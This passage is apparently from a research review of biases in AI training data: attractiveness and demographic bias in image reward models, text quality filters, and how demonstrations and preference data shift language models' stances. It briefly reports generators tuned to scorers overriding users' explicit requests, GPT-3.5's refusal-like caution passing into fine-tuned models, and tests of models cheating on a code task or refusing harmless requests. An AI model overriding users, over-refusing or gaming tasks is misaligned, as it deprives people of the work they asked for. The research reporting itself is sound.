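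The cleanest comparison is between the two real photographs in each set, since neither contains a generator's mistakes. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whether they were asked about quality (p = 0.0018) or aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger with the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). People who believe they are judging image quality are thus partly judging the face. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the images, so ranking a face highly may have made it seem more attractive.

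The researchers used these choices to simulate a leaderboard with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which each win takes points from the loser. They matched the less attractive real photograph in each set against the more attractive generated face. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning about two comparisons in three. When the real photographs were the more attractive ones, they led by only about 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller. Mannering and colleagues made these match-ups lopsided on purpose. They say the results show a weakness in leaderboards but don't measure the error in any real one.

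To test whether the scorers had learned the same pattern, the team edited 100 celebrity faces along 40 labelled attributes, such as "young", "chubby" and "attractive". They measured how closely the scores correlated with the strength of each edit.

| Scorer | Strongest correlation | Correlation with "attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Attractive | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Attractive | 0.52 |
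| MPS | Attractive | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes (−0.39) | 0.30 |
| LAION predictor | Blond hair (0.37) | Not in the top five |
| CLIP | Heavy makeup (−0.33) | Not in the top five |

MPS is another scorer trained on human preferences. Mannering and colleagues treat CLIP and the LAION predictor as controls without preference training, and conclude that the pattern comes from preference data. CLIP is a good control because several of the scorers started from it. The LAION predictor is less suitable because it learned from human ratings, although its raters seldom had to choose between two faces. How ratings are collected may therefore matter as much as whether a scorer is trained on them.

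ImageReward fits that idea. Its annotators had to judge each image's match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the images, and its scores have the weakest link with attractiveness among the five preference scorers. The link disappeared when the scorer received a detailed caption for each face. But ImageReward also has a different network and different training pictures, so the instructions may not be the reason its link is weaker.

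Editing a face to look more "attractive" can also change its age, sex or sharpness. The team therefore checked HPSv3 on two sets of real photographs labeled for attractiveness, and its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with the labels in both. This correlation is weaker than the 0.52 on edited faces, but the bias is evidently not just a side effect of the editing.

Generators trained on these scores also acquire the bias. Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to score highly on HPSv2.1, and a small face generator to score highly on PickScore. Over three rounds of training, the faces became more attractive, according to a separate model that estimates attractiveness from 0 to 1. They also became younger and more feminine. This is stronger evidence than ReNO of the effects of preference training, because here the generator itself changed.

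The team also used ReNO on the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". With the generator PixArt-α, estimated attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87, and the HPSv2.1 score rose too. HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward images that match the prompt, but here it rewarded nearly the opposite of what the prompt described.

The scorers seem to favor women in some tests and men in others. In a run of 300 face pictures with HPSv2.1, 61 people changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. In Abdel Magid and colleagues' occupation test, ImageReward turned more than 39% of the women into men. Prompts for a face seem to lead to a preference for young women, while prompts for a job lead to results that match assumptions about who does it, although the two tests also used different scorers.

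As a remedy, the team tried correcting the scores afterwards. If S is the original score and A the estimated attractiveness, the corrected score is

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

They chose β₀ and β₁ to keep Ŝ close to S while making it carry as little information as possible about A. On faces from five generators, correlations between score and attractiveness ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from about zero to 0.11 after it. The correction takes little effort and works well by that measure, but it depends on a model of attractiveness that reflects its own raters' taste. The team also didn't test whether a generator tuned on corrected scores would draw more ordinary faces. They consider the effect of the instructions the more durable finding, since better wording could reduce the bias before it gets into the data.

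### Requests for ugly or bleak pictures

A user might want a picture that most people would dislike, such as a blurred, badly lit street for a poster about loneliness. Guo and colleagues tested whether scorers and generators can handle such requests. They took 300 captions of ordinary photographs and had a language model rewrite each to include two to four qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a negative mood. Each generator then made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewritten version.

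Given the rewritten prompt and both pictures, a scorer that follows the prompt should usually score the deliberately unattractive picture higher. A large vision-language model, which agreed well with human judges, was used to determine which picture fitted the prompt better. BLIP and CLIP, which had no preference training, chose correctly 96.5% and 91.3% of the time. Among the scorers trained on preferences, PickScore was correct 85.1% of the time, ImageReward 76.2%, HPSv2.1 56.5% and HPSv3 38.1%.

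HPSv3 therefore did worse than chance, even though it has the most advanced network of these scorers. It could probably interpret the prompts but weighted appearance more heavily. Its raters had been told not to judge only how well a picture matched its text, so they were asked to do roughly the same. PickScore did about as well as GPT-5, a general-purpose model included for comparison, so learning from preferences doesn't always have such a severe effect.

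HPSv3 had similar trouble with emotions. The researchers made pictures of happy people and edited them to look angry, afraid or sad. When the prompt described the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching picture higher only 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP's figures were 96%, 79% and 95%.

The researchers also generated a clean picture of the same content for each of 2,928 real photographs that use blur, grain or extreme exposure on purpose. Although the prompt asked for the photograph's style, HPSv3 rated the clean pictures 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while attractive generated pictures usually score between 10 and 15.

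DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1 tuned to score highly on HPSv2.1 and CLIP, is the clearest case among the generators. About 64% of the time, the picture it made from the rewritten prompt fitted that prompt no better than the picture it made from the original caption. FLUX.1 Krea, whose developers openly gave it a particular taste, followed the rewritten prompts best among the FLUX versions. But tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 on PickScore did not make it worse at following them, although its pictures did become more conventionally attractive.

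From these results, Guo and colleagues argue against aligning generators to a universal taste. An average preference is a statistic that belongs to no particular person. When a generator follows the average instead of the prompt, its developers have in effect overruled the user. They also worry about what they call "reversed alignment", in which people who keep getting prettified pictures gradually adapt their taste to the model's output. Their experiments don't test this claim, since they measured models and not users.

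Guo and colleagues accept that a system may favour general taste when the user hasn't asked for anything else. They criticise it for doing so when the user has explicitly asked for something different, where their argument is much stronger. They answer the objection that the requested qualities are defects by saying that only lack of clarity could count as one. They add that Google's Nano Banana makes both polished and deliberately ugly pictures well, so a developer can offer both without sacrificing either.

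The prompts are a little artificial, because a language model assembled them from a list of qualities that raters dislike, and few users would ask for several of these at once. The photographs and the emotion tests don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion, at least for HPSv3.

### Skin tone in generated and real faces

Many of these tests use generated or edited pictures. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) reports a case where such pictures gave a misleading answer. Xu took 54 faces from the generator SDXL and 210 from real photographs, made only the skin lighter or darker in small steps, and scored every version with the LAION predictor, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2.

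On the generated faces, the LAION predictor seemed to score darker skin higher. Xu's measure of asymmetry, which is negative when darker versions score higher than lighter ones, was −0.211. On the real faces it was +0.032, a tilt toward lighter skin that was less than a sixth as strong. The main pattern on the real faces was that the unaltered photograph scored higher than both the lighter and darker versions.

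To test whether changes to skin in particular lowered the scores, Xu changed the lightness of everything except the skin by the same amounts. Scores from the LAION predictor and PickScore fell about as much as when he changed the skin. He concludes that these two scorers rate unaltered pictures higher, whatever the alteration, though PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred photographs.

The reversal in the headline result came from the LAION predictor. PickScore showed no clear asymmetry on either generated or real faces. HPSv2's asymmetry also changed direction, but both values were tiny. Small score differences can still matter when a developer keeps only the best of several pictures. When HPSv2 was used to pick the best of four pictures in a simulation, it favoured darker skin among the generated faces and lighter skin among the real ones. It was also the only scorer whose response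 to the changes differed reliably between racial groups, although each group had only about 30 photographs.

Xu's explanation is that SDXL changes other things, such as lighting, when it draws people with different skin tones. A scorer that responds to the lighting will appear to respond to the skin. This is a problem for audits that compare generated faces and attribute any difference in score to race. It applies to Abdel Magid and colleagues' rankings, which come from synthetic sets of faces. Repeating the comparison with real photographs might give smaller differences or a different order.

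Xu says his test doesn't refute the results of Abdel Magid and colleagues. Making a face slightly lighter doesn't change its hair or features, so the test can't show how a scorer treats people of different races. Abdel Magid and colleagues had considered measuring skin tone but rejected it, partly because it varies so much with a generator's lighting. The shift from Black to White under ReNO is also less vulnerable to this problem than the rankings are. Lighting may be part of the reason that a White doctor scores higher, but the person in the picture still changes when the image is optimized for the score.

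## Text filters that take Wikipedia, books and news as good writing

Developers of language models were scoring their training data before LAION released its aesthetic predictor for images. In 2020, OpenAI trained a quality classifier for GPT-3 with Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages linked from popular Reddit posts. It counted anything from those sources as a positive example, and so used a text's origin as the sign of its quality.

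### How a match report could fail

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description, using an open copy of WebText. Their version gives a weight to each word and each pair of neighbouring words, and combines the weights into a score from 0 to 1. It correctly distinguished reference texts from ordinary pages 91.7% of the time. The score reflects whether a page is accurate or well argued only as far as that shows in the choice of words.

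In effect, each word multiplies the odds that a page is a reference text. Suppose an amateur football club posts this after a match: "We had a great time on Saturday. Thanks to all the parents, and see you next week!" A newspaper might write: "The club won its fourth match of the season with two goals in the second half." If the odds start even and "we", "thanks" and "see you" are each half as common in reference texts as on ordinary pages, the odds for the club's post fall to 1 to 8, a score of 0.11. If "its", "season" and "second half" are each twice as common in reference texts, the newspaper's odds rise to 8 to 1, a score of 0.89. These ratios are invented, but they show how a page with no mistakes can score low because it uses words, such as "thanks", that are more common on ordinary web pages than in encyclopedias.

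Writing about sport can score highly with the filter. In 10,000 opinion pieces from school newspapers, those about sport scored 25 percentage points higher than those about food, and those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a piece's score by about 5 points, and doubling its length raised it by 9. Among the examples Gururangan and colleagues print, a chatty interview with a student about to graduate scored 0.001, while an article about the American football player Colin Kaepernick's advertisement for Nike scored 0.99.

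GPT-3's developers favoured pages that their classifier scored highly, but they also sampled some low-scoring ones. The survey *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023) explains this kind of sampling as a way to avoid biases in the classifier.

Other people had already selected the reference texts. A page entered WebText if a Reddit post linking to it got at least three upvotes. In 2016, about 71% of Reddit's users were men and 59% were between 18 and 29. In the open copy of WebText, 1% of the websites supply 75% of the documents, with the BBC and the Guardian at the top.

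### The high school newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 American high schools published between 2010 and 2019, all on the same website template. It is usually hard to know who wrote a web page, but these articles came from schools with known addresses, so the researchers could match each school to census data on its area and to federal data on the school. They then ran a regression on the average scores of 968 schools.

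With the other factors held constant, a school's average score rose by one percentage point for any of these differences:

- 14 points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 points more of the adults nearby having a college degree
- home values twice as high
- four times as many students

Each effect is modest, but they add up. By these estimates, a school of 2,000 students in an entirely urban county, where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, would score about 14 points higher than a school of 250 in an entirely rural county, where 20% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. However, all the measured factors together explain only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

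The finding about wealth is the least secure. When the researchers added the racial make-up of the schools to the regression, the effect of home values was no longer statistically significant. It also lost significance when they added the Republican share of the 2016 vote, as did the effect of living in a rural area. These factors overlap too much for the data to separate their effects cleanly. The effects of adult education and school size held up in all three versions. Public schools also scored slightly higher than private ones, which privilege alone doesn't explain.

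The filter may favour students at well-resourced schools because they write better. To test whether its scores reflect quality, Gururangan and colleagues compared them with three other standards.

The filter's scores for 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades. The scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while essays on whether it is best to travel with a tour guide averaged 0.05. The researchers found no clear difference in scores between news outlets that fact-checkers consider reliable and those they consider unreliable, and one article containing COVID disinformation scored 0.98. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than Pulitzer-winning non-fiction and novels, and also lower than fan fiction.

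OpenAI didn't build the filter to check facts or judge poetry, so two of these failures are unsurprising. The essays are the strongest evidence that the score is a poor measure of writing skill, because they are all the same kind of writing and examiners had graded them for skill. The filter may still remove spam and boilerplate well, which these tests didn't cover.

### What happened to 10 million websites

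School newspapers are a small part of the web. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) covered much more of it in *AboutMe* by using pages where website owners describe themselves. They found 10.3 million sites with such a page in Common Crawl and paired each of these pages with another chosen at random from the same site.

They sorted the self-descriptions into 50 topics by vocabulary. To find people's occupations, they labelled about 1,000 sentences by hand and fine-tuned a language model to spot the words people use for their roles, as in "I am a designer, entrepreneur, and mother". The model found at least one role for 78% of the individuals. Another program matched place names to countries for 63% of the sites, with about 91% accuracy.

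The researchers then applied ten filters to the paired pages. Four were classifiers of the GPT-3 type, one scored how predictable a page was to a language model trained on Wikipedia, one was a set of rules about length, repetition and common words, and four detected whether a page was in English. Because developers use different thresholds, the researchers looked at the lowest-scoring 10% and the highest-scoring 10% of pages for most filters. If a filter were neutral toward a topic or occupation, about 10% of the pages in that category would fall in each group.

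The four classifiers had the same design and the same ordinary web pages as negative examples. Only the positive examples differed.

| Positive examples | Topics most often in the top 10% | Topics most often in the bottom 10% | Occupations most often in the top 10% | Occupations most often in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit links (as for GPT-3) | News 27%, film 24% | Homes 21%, real estate 18% | Correspondent 38%, game developer 37% | Home inspector 33%, realtor 24% |
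| Reddit links | News 32%, writing and books 20% | Real estate 20%, homes 18% | Game developer 43%, game designer 39% | Home inspector 31%, residential specialist 27% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News 28%, clubs 23% | Blogs 21%, furniture and jewellery 20% | Correspondent 32%, mayor 30% | Quilter 25%, home inspector 24% |
| Wikipedia | Research and universities 26%, film 25% | Cleaning and repair 22%, homes 20% | Laureate 35%, soprano 33% | Wedding planner 21%, home inspector 20% |

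Changing the positive examples affected which groups scored highest more than which scored lowest. Reddit links favoured people who make games, and Wikipedia favoured sopranos and laureates, but home inspectors scored low with all four sets of examples. Many of the low-scoring pages may be listings and advertisements that a developer would be happy to exclude. The study doesn't report how many of them were worth reading.

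The filtering method matters as well as the reference texts. The Wikipedia classifier and the Wikipedia-trained language model ranked the 50 topics quite differently, with a correlation of 0.38. So knowing that a developer used Wikipedia as the standard isn't enough to predict what the filter removed.

Pages by people in more prestigious occupations scored slightly higher on all five filters that used a reference text. Lucy and colleagues had also expected organisations to score higher than individuals, since organisations can pay for editing, but individuals scored higher on every filter. Pages from the richest countries had no clear advantage over those from poorer ones.

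The regional gaps came mostly from the filters that detect English. One of them removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. About 29% of the Eastern Asian sites fell into one low-scoring topic, industrial equipment, and many pages mixed English with another language. These filters still gave Asian pages the lowest scores after the researchers adjusted for topic. The rules about length and repetition removed 31% of Eastern Asian pages and 26% of Northern European ones. The quality classifiers' scores generally depended more on a page's topic than on its region.

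### When a language model grades the pages

Newer open datasets rely less on the reputation of Wikipedia and books. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes FineWeb-Edu, a selection from 15 trillion tokens of web text. The AI company Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small model to imitate the grades and used it to score the whole collection. Pages that scored at least 3 were kept, leaving 1.3 trillion tokens. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, so lowering the threshold by one point adds about a quarter of the original collection.

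The standard here is a written prompt that instructs Llama 3 to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, so that it doesn't favour highly technical pages such as the abstracts of scientific papers. This is easier to inspect than a collection of books, since anyone can read the prompt, but the results still depend on how Llama 3 interprets "educational".

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, chose different positive examples. They combined OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic set of instructions and answers for training AI assistants, with the highest-voted answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that this favours text in the form of questions and answers over encyclopedic prose. Reddit's voters therefore helped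 set the standard for both GPT-3, through the links they liked, and DataComp-LM, through the explanations they liked.

Later developers have combined these standards and applied them to other languages. For *MiniCPM4* (2025), a family of small language models, the positive examples included pages that a language model had graded highly, OpenHermes, Explain Like I'm Five, real educational material and synthetic textbooks. *Fanar*'s developers (2025) reused FineWeb-Edu's prompt with minor changes for their Arabic-centred AI platform and dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of their data. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reported that versions of the FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM classifiers for other languages work about as well as existing methods. The researchers found no sign that the adaptation introduced a bias, but any preference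 already in the English classifiers could carry over, and pages in twenty languages might then be judged by a standard of educational quality written in English.

### What the newer classifiers prefer

FineWeb-Edu's developers compared the topics before and after filtering. The filter strongly favoured education, history, culture and politics, and cut business, law, entertainment, travel and real estate. It also cut film, which most of the older classifiers in *AboutMe* favoured. The older classifiers also disfavoured real estate.

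Style also affects how filters score a page. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) asked a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. With a threshold of 3, between 5% and 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted, depending on which of three classifiers scored them. The rewritten pages scored higher in all 26 subject areas.

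The rewriting may have improved some pages, for instance by clarifying a muddled explanation, and those pages would deserve higher scores. The researchers also acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces errors. But the effect is large and consistent enough that the classifiers probably reward text to some degree for looking like an encyclopedia. The same doubt applies to other filters. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), the researchers couldn't determine whether their classifier had learned to detect quality or only the formatting that its positive examples share, such as Wikipedia's markup.

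Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also had students grade 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's criteria. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's, which suggests that the model scores pages too highly. However, the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 filters on African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak. Thirteen were more likely to remove texts in this variety than texts in the English associated with white Americans. By the paper's count, African American Language makes up 0.03% of the documents in FineWeb and 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu.

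The counts depend on an automatic detector that makes many mistakes. When speakers of the dialect checked texts from another web collection, they found the dialect's features in fewer than a third of the texts that the detector was most confident about. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names, which a quality filter ought to remove. So the true gap could be considerably smaller than thirty-fold. Also, two of the three filters that didn't disfavour the dialect had Wikipedia among their reference texts. If formal reference texts fully explained the gap, these filters should have been among those that disfavoured the dialect most.

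Filters against offensive text also flag sentences that people would keep. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) found that human annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences in a sample weighted towards disputed cases.

### Benchmark gains, and what the benchmarks ask

The case for filtering is that it improves models' test scores. Hugging Face trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, drawn from its data before and after filtering. Filtering raised the score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, which asks school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Guessing on MMLU gives about 25%, so the margin over guessing rose from about 8 points to about 12.

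DataComp-LM shows the same at a larger scale. Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments with fixed training recipes, so that differences in results would come from the data. Changing only the details of the filter raised a seven-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 35% to 44%. Their final model reached 64%, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much computation to train.

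But the tests resemble the positive examples. FineWeb-Edu's filter selects pages that teach school subjects, and MMLU and ARC test knowledge of those subjects. *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a small language model, compares FineWeb-Edu with DataComp-LM. Training on FineWeb-Edu led to higher scores on MMLU, ARC and a third educational test, while DataComp-LM's more conversational data led to higher scores on two tests of everyday common sense. The developers attributed this to the datasets' contents and settled on a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DataComp-LM.

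Nait Saada and colleagues studied why filtering raises test scores even when it makes a model worse at predicting the reference texts. They sorted one reference set into tenths by filter score and found that the top tenth was the most similar to the ARC questions. In effect, the filter selected web pages that resembled the part of the reference set most like the test. A different method, designed to reproduce the whole reference set, made models better at predicting it but raised test scores less. Even when reference text is plentiful, training on filtered text can work better than training on the reference text itself. A model trained on a large, moderately filtered collection scored 50.1%, while one trained on a second, stricter selection that used this collection as its reference scored 53.8%.

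They conclude that this kind of filtering should only count as "a way to better align with downstream evaluations". That seems slightly harsh, since Li and colleagues' model also did about as well as Llama 3 8B on average across 53 tasks, and many people do want help with exam-style questions. But the tests now also shape what counts as good text. Hugging Face chose its threshold of 3 for the best trade-off between benchmarks. Li and colleagues found that people's judgements of quality had limited value for identifying good training data, by which they meant data that raise test scores. A poem or a page of local gossip has little chance under this definition, however much somebody might enjoy reading it, because none of the tests cover writing like that.

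### From the filter to what a model writes

A comparison in *The FineWeb Datasets* seems to be the closest anyone has come to tracing these preferences into a trained model. It measured how well models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu predicted text from many sources. The FineWeb-Edu model was better on Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code. The FineWeb model was better on general web text, Reddit, tweets in African American English, and 4chan and Gab, two sites known for abusive posts. The filter thus made the model worse at predicting both a dialect and hate forums, and a developer who wants only the second effect would need a more precise tool.

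Because the comparison was controlled, it is good evidence that the filter changed the models. But it measures how well a model predicts other people's text, not what the model writes. A model that predicts a dialect poorly will probably understand its speakers less well and use it less often, but the developers didn't test either. Gururangan and colleagues cite findings that chatbots do worse with minority dialects, which is consistent with this, though those systems differ in many ways besides their filters.

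No published study appears to trace how a filter's preference for certain writers or styles affects the text a model produces. The experiment would be fairly easy, because Hugging Face has released both sets of models. A researcher could give each the same openings, such as the first line of a letter or a match report, and compare the dialect, formality and subject matter of the continuations. Users might still not see any difference, because developers then fine-tune the base model on demonstrations.

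## Written demonstrations and the positions a model takes

Whoever writes a demonstration has to decide what a good answer looks like. A pancake recipe mostly needs to be correct and clear. For a question about abortion or immigration, the writer must also take a side, present several, or decline to answer, and the model can learn to do the same.

### Forty contractors and a thousand examples

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a family of models that follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the company picked people who handled sensitive prompts well in a screening test and whose labels tended to match the researchers' own. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The demonstrations covered about 13,000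 prompts, nearly all in English.

The contractors relied partly on their own taste, but researchers wrote their instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. During training, the contractors were to put helpfulness to the user first, even if a request might be harmful, but in the final evaluations they were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had joined through a waitlist that began with the company's employees. Ouyang and colleagues list these influences and say they aren't claiming that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

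"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" also tested whether its results depended on the contractors who had produced the training data. A second group from the same agencies, who had taken no screening test and produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. This is reassuring about helpfulness, where GPT-3 was easy to beat, but it is weak evidence about contested questions. The contractors marked outputs that expressed an opinion or a moral judgement, but these were too rare for a reliable comparison between the models.

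Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *LIMA* that far fewer demonstrations are enough. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a Meta model with 65 billion parameters, on exactly 1,000. Their reasoning, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, is that a model gets almost all of its knowledge from pre-training, and fine-tuning only teaches it which style and format to use with people. Dai and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why 2,000 pictures were enough for Emu.

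The 1,000 examples included 400 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 wikiHow articles, and 150 stories and poems from Reddit. The team wrote 200 answers itself and lightly edited some of the other 50, which came from an existing instruction set. To make the examples sound like one helpful assistant, it dropped Stack Exchange answers that were too short, too long or in the first person. Removing first-person answers may leave a model that states opinions as if they were facts, because "I think" marks a statement as an opinion. GPT-3's web filter had also tended to give lower scores to writing that used "I".

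Raters judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The comparison with Alpaca is more informative, because Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the same LLaMA model on Alpaca's 52,000 machine-written examples, and raters tended to prefer LIMA. But 230 of the 300 test prompts came from coworkers of the people who wrote LIMA's training examples, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that contact between the two groups gave them some shared assumptions.

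A thousand examples therefore seem to be enough to give a strong base model a style. The LIMA tests didn't cover whether the examples also determine its positions. If fine-tuning selects from what a model already contains, it might select a political stance as easily as a tone of voice, since the web contains every side of the immigration debate. The closest evidence is about refusals. Thirteen of the examples showed the assistant refusing all or part of a harmful request. LIMA then responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

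### Measuring a model's position

Zhou and colleagues found it laborious to write varied prompts and answers by hand, and other developers have used models instead. The Alpaca team started from 175 instructions and answers written by people, and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate the rest. OpenAI had tuned that model with human feedback, as it had InstructGPT. In WildChat, real users wrote the prompts, but OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. A developer who fine-tunes on either set is training a model to answer like an earlier one, and indirectly like the people who trained that earlier model.

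Bhatia and colleagues measured how these two sets affect a model's positions, using the average probabilities of support, neutrality and opposition. A result of (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) on immigration would mean the model's answers are mostly neutral, with three times as much support as opposition.

The questions came from PRISM, a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reworded the prompts as questions and removed those it classified as not involving values. Bhatia and colleagues kept 50 questions on each of 11 topics, 550 in all. They fine-tuned four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion, and generated five answers to every question with each saved version. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

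Two measures describe how a model's stances change during a stage of training. Drift magnitude is the probability of a stance at the end minus its probability at the start. Drift time is the fraction of the training steps that pass before that probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point.

After training on WildChat, the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training made three passes through about 256,000 examples, so the neutral share was near its peak after roughly 69,000 examples, about a quarter of the way through the first pass. That is quick, but it is still many more examples than LIMA used, although few of the 69,000 can have been about immigration.

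The models moved towards the stances in their training data. Of the examples that resembled the 550 questions, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which was known for cautious answers that resembled refusals. If they are right, the models fine-tuned on WildChat learned a company's caution from its chatbot, even though neither dataset was meant to teach opinions.

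One proposed explanation for Alpaca's lean is that machine-written data tends to be agreeable. This is less convincing, because it depends on how the questions are worded. A model that answered yes to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" would count as opposing immigration. Agreeableness would produce support only if most of the questions were phrased in the topic's favour.

The "neutral" label also covers different kinds of answers. It applies to a careful summary of both sides, and presumably also to a refusal to discuss the subject. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, or around 200 words, so one that began with the case for immigration could be cut off before it reached the case against, and look one-sided.

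GPT-4o's labels seem reliable. Two of the researchers checked 100 of them and agreed with 92%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers. But the two commercial chatbots may share a standard of neutrality that many people would dispute.

Bhatia and colleagues also leave open how much of a model's position comes from pre-training. They measured base models as a starting point, but didn't vary the pre-training data. A base model may continue the text instead of answering a question, so some of the early drift could come from the model learning to answer. A cleaner test of the demonstrations themselves would have several models and people answer the same prompts.

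### Why preference training changed little

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used three methods: DPO; proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains the model against a separate reward model; and SimPO, which is similar to DPO but needs no reference model. The table shows the change in support for each topic after training on UltraFeedback.

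| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as minimal, which fits some of these numbers better than others. SimPO's change of 0.18 on immigration is larger than the 0.15 that Alpaca added during SFT. Still, none of the changes is as large as the one WildChat produced, and the order of the stances mostly stayed the same.

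Their explanation is that the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets hardly differ in stance. Most pairs differ in length, tone or writing style. Suppose that after SFT a model's answers on a topic are 60% neutral, 30% supportive and 10% opposed. If raters reward clear formatting, and clear formatting is equally common in all three groups, preference training makes the answers tidier without changing the percentages. If raters instead gave supportive answers one extra point of reward, with β at 1, the ideal solution would raise the share of supportive answers from 30% to 54%.

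To test this, the team took 9,453 prompts from the two datasets and had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write one supportive and one opposing answer to each. They then made two versions of the data, one with the supportive answers marked as chosen and one with the opposing answers marked as chosen.

DPO then raised support for immigration in the smaller Llama model by 0.53 when the supportive answers were the chosen ones. When the opposing answers were chosen, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition, which did not become its main stance. DPO compares the model with its state after SFT, so it strengthened a position the model already favoured more easily than it reversed one. SimPO raised support by only 0.15, probably because its training signal fades once the chosen answer is ahead of the rejected one by a set margin.

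With PPO, support didn't change in one version and fell by 0.02 in the other. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and they found larger drifts when they reduced it. But the penalty doesn't explain why PPO raised support for immigration by 0.11 with UltraFeedback, where the answers barely differ in stance, and didn't raise it with pairs built to differ. The runs may have had different starting points or settings. The lack of contrast in ordinary preference data is therefore a good explanation for the DPO results, but at best a partial one for the PPO results.

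The effect of β also depends on the method. For DPO, the reported drifts are larger with a larger β, although in the ideal solution a larger β keeps a model closer to its reference. This may be because β also scales the size of each training update, so a larger value could move the model further in a short run.

Given these results, developers who care about a model's positions have reason to check the demonstrations first. The results also show that later training can change those positions if someone puts a clear contrast into the data, whether or not users know about it.

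### The same stage in larger models

A model with eight billion parameters is small by current standards, but some evidence comes from much larger ones. In 2026 the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind took the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them only the SFT stage of Gemini's training. The team then compared the resulting models with the finished models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning.

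The two kinds of model behaved much alike in tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones, and cheating on a programming task where the model had to make code run faster. The team also compared their responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The team had expected a different result, and it doesn't extend the finding to other companies' models.

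This supports the view that SFT accounts for much of the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the demonstrations alone are responsible. The team attributes the behaviour to pre-training and SFT together and, unlike Bhatia and colleagues, didn't compare two different sets of demonstrations. Also, the tests were about safety, so a model's stance on immigration could still change during reinforcement learning.

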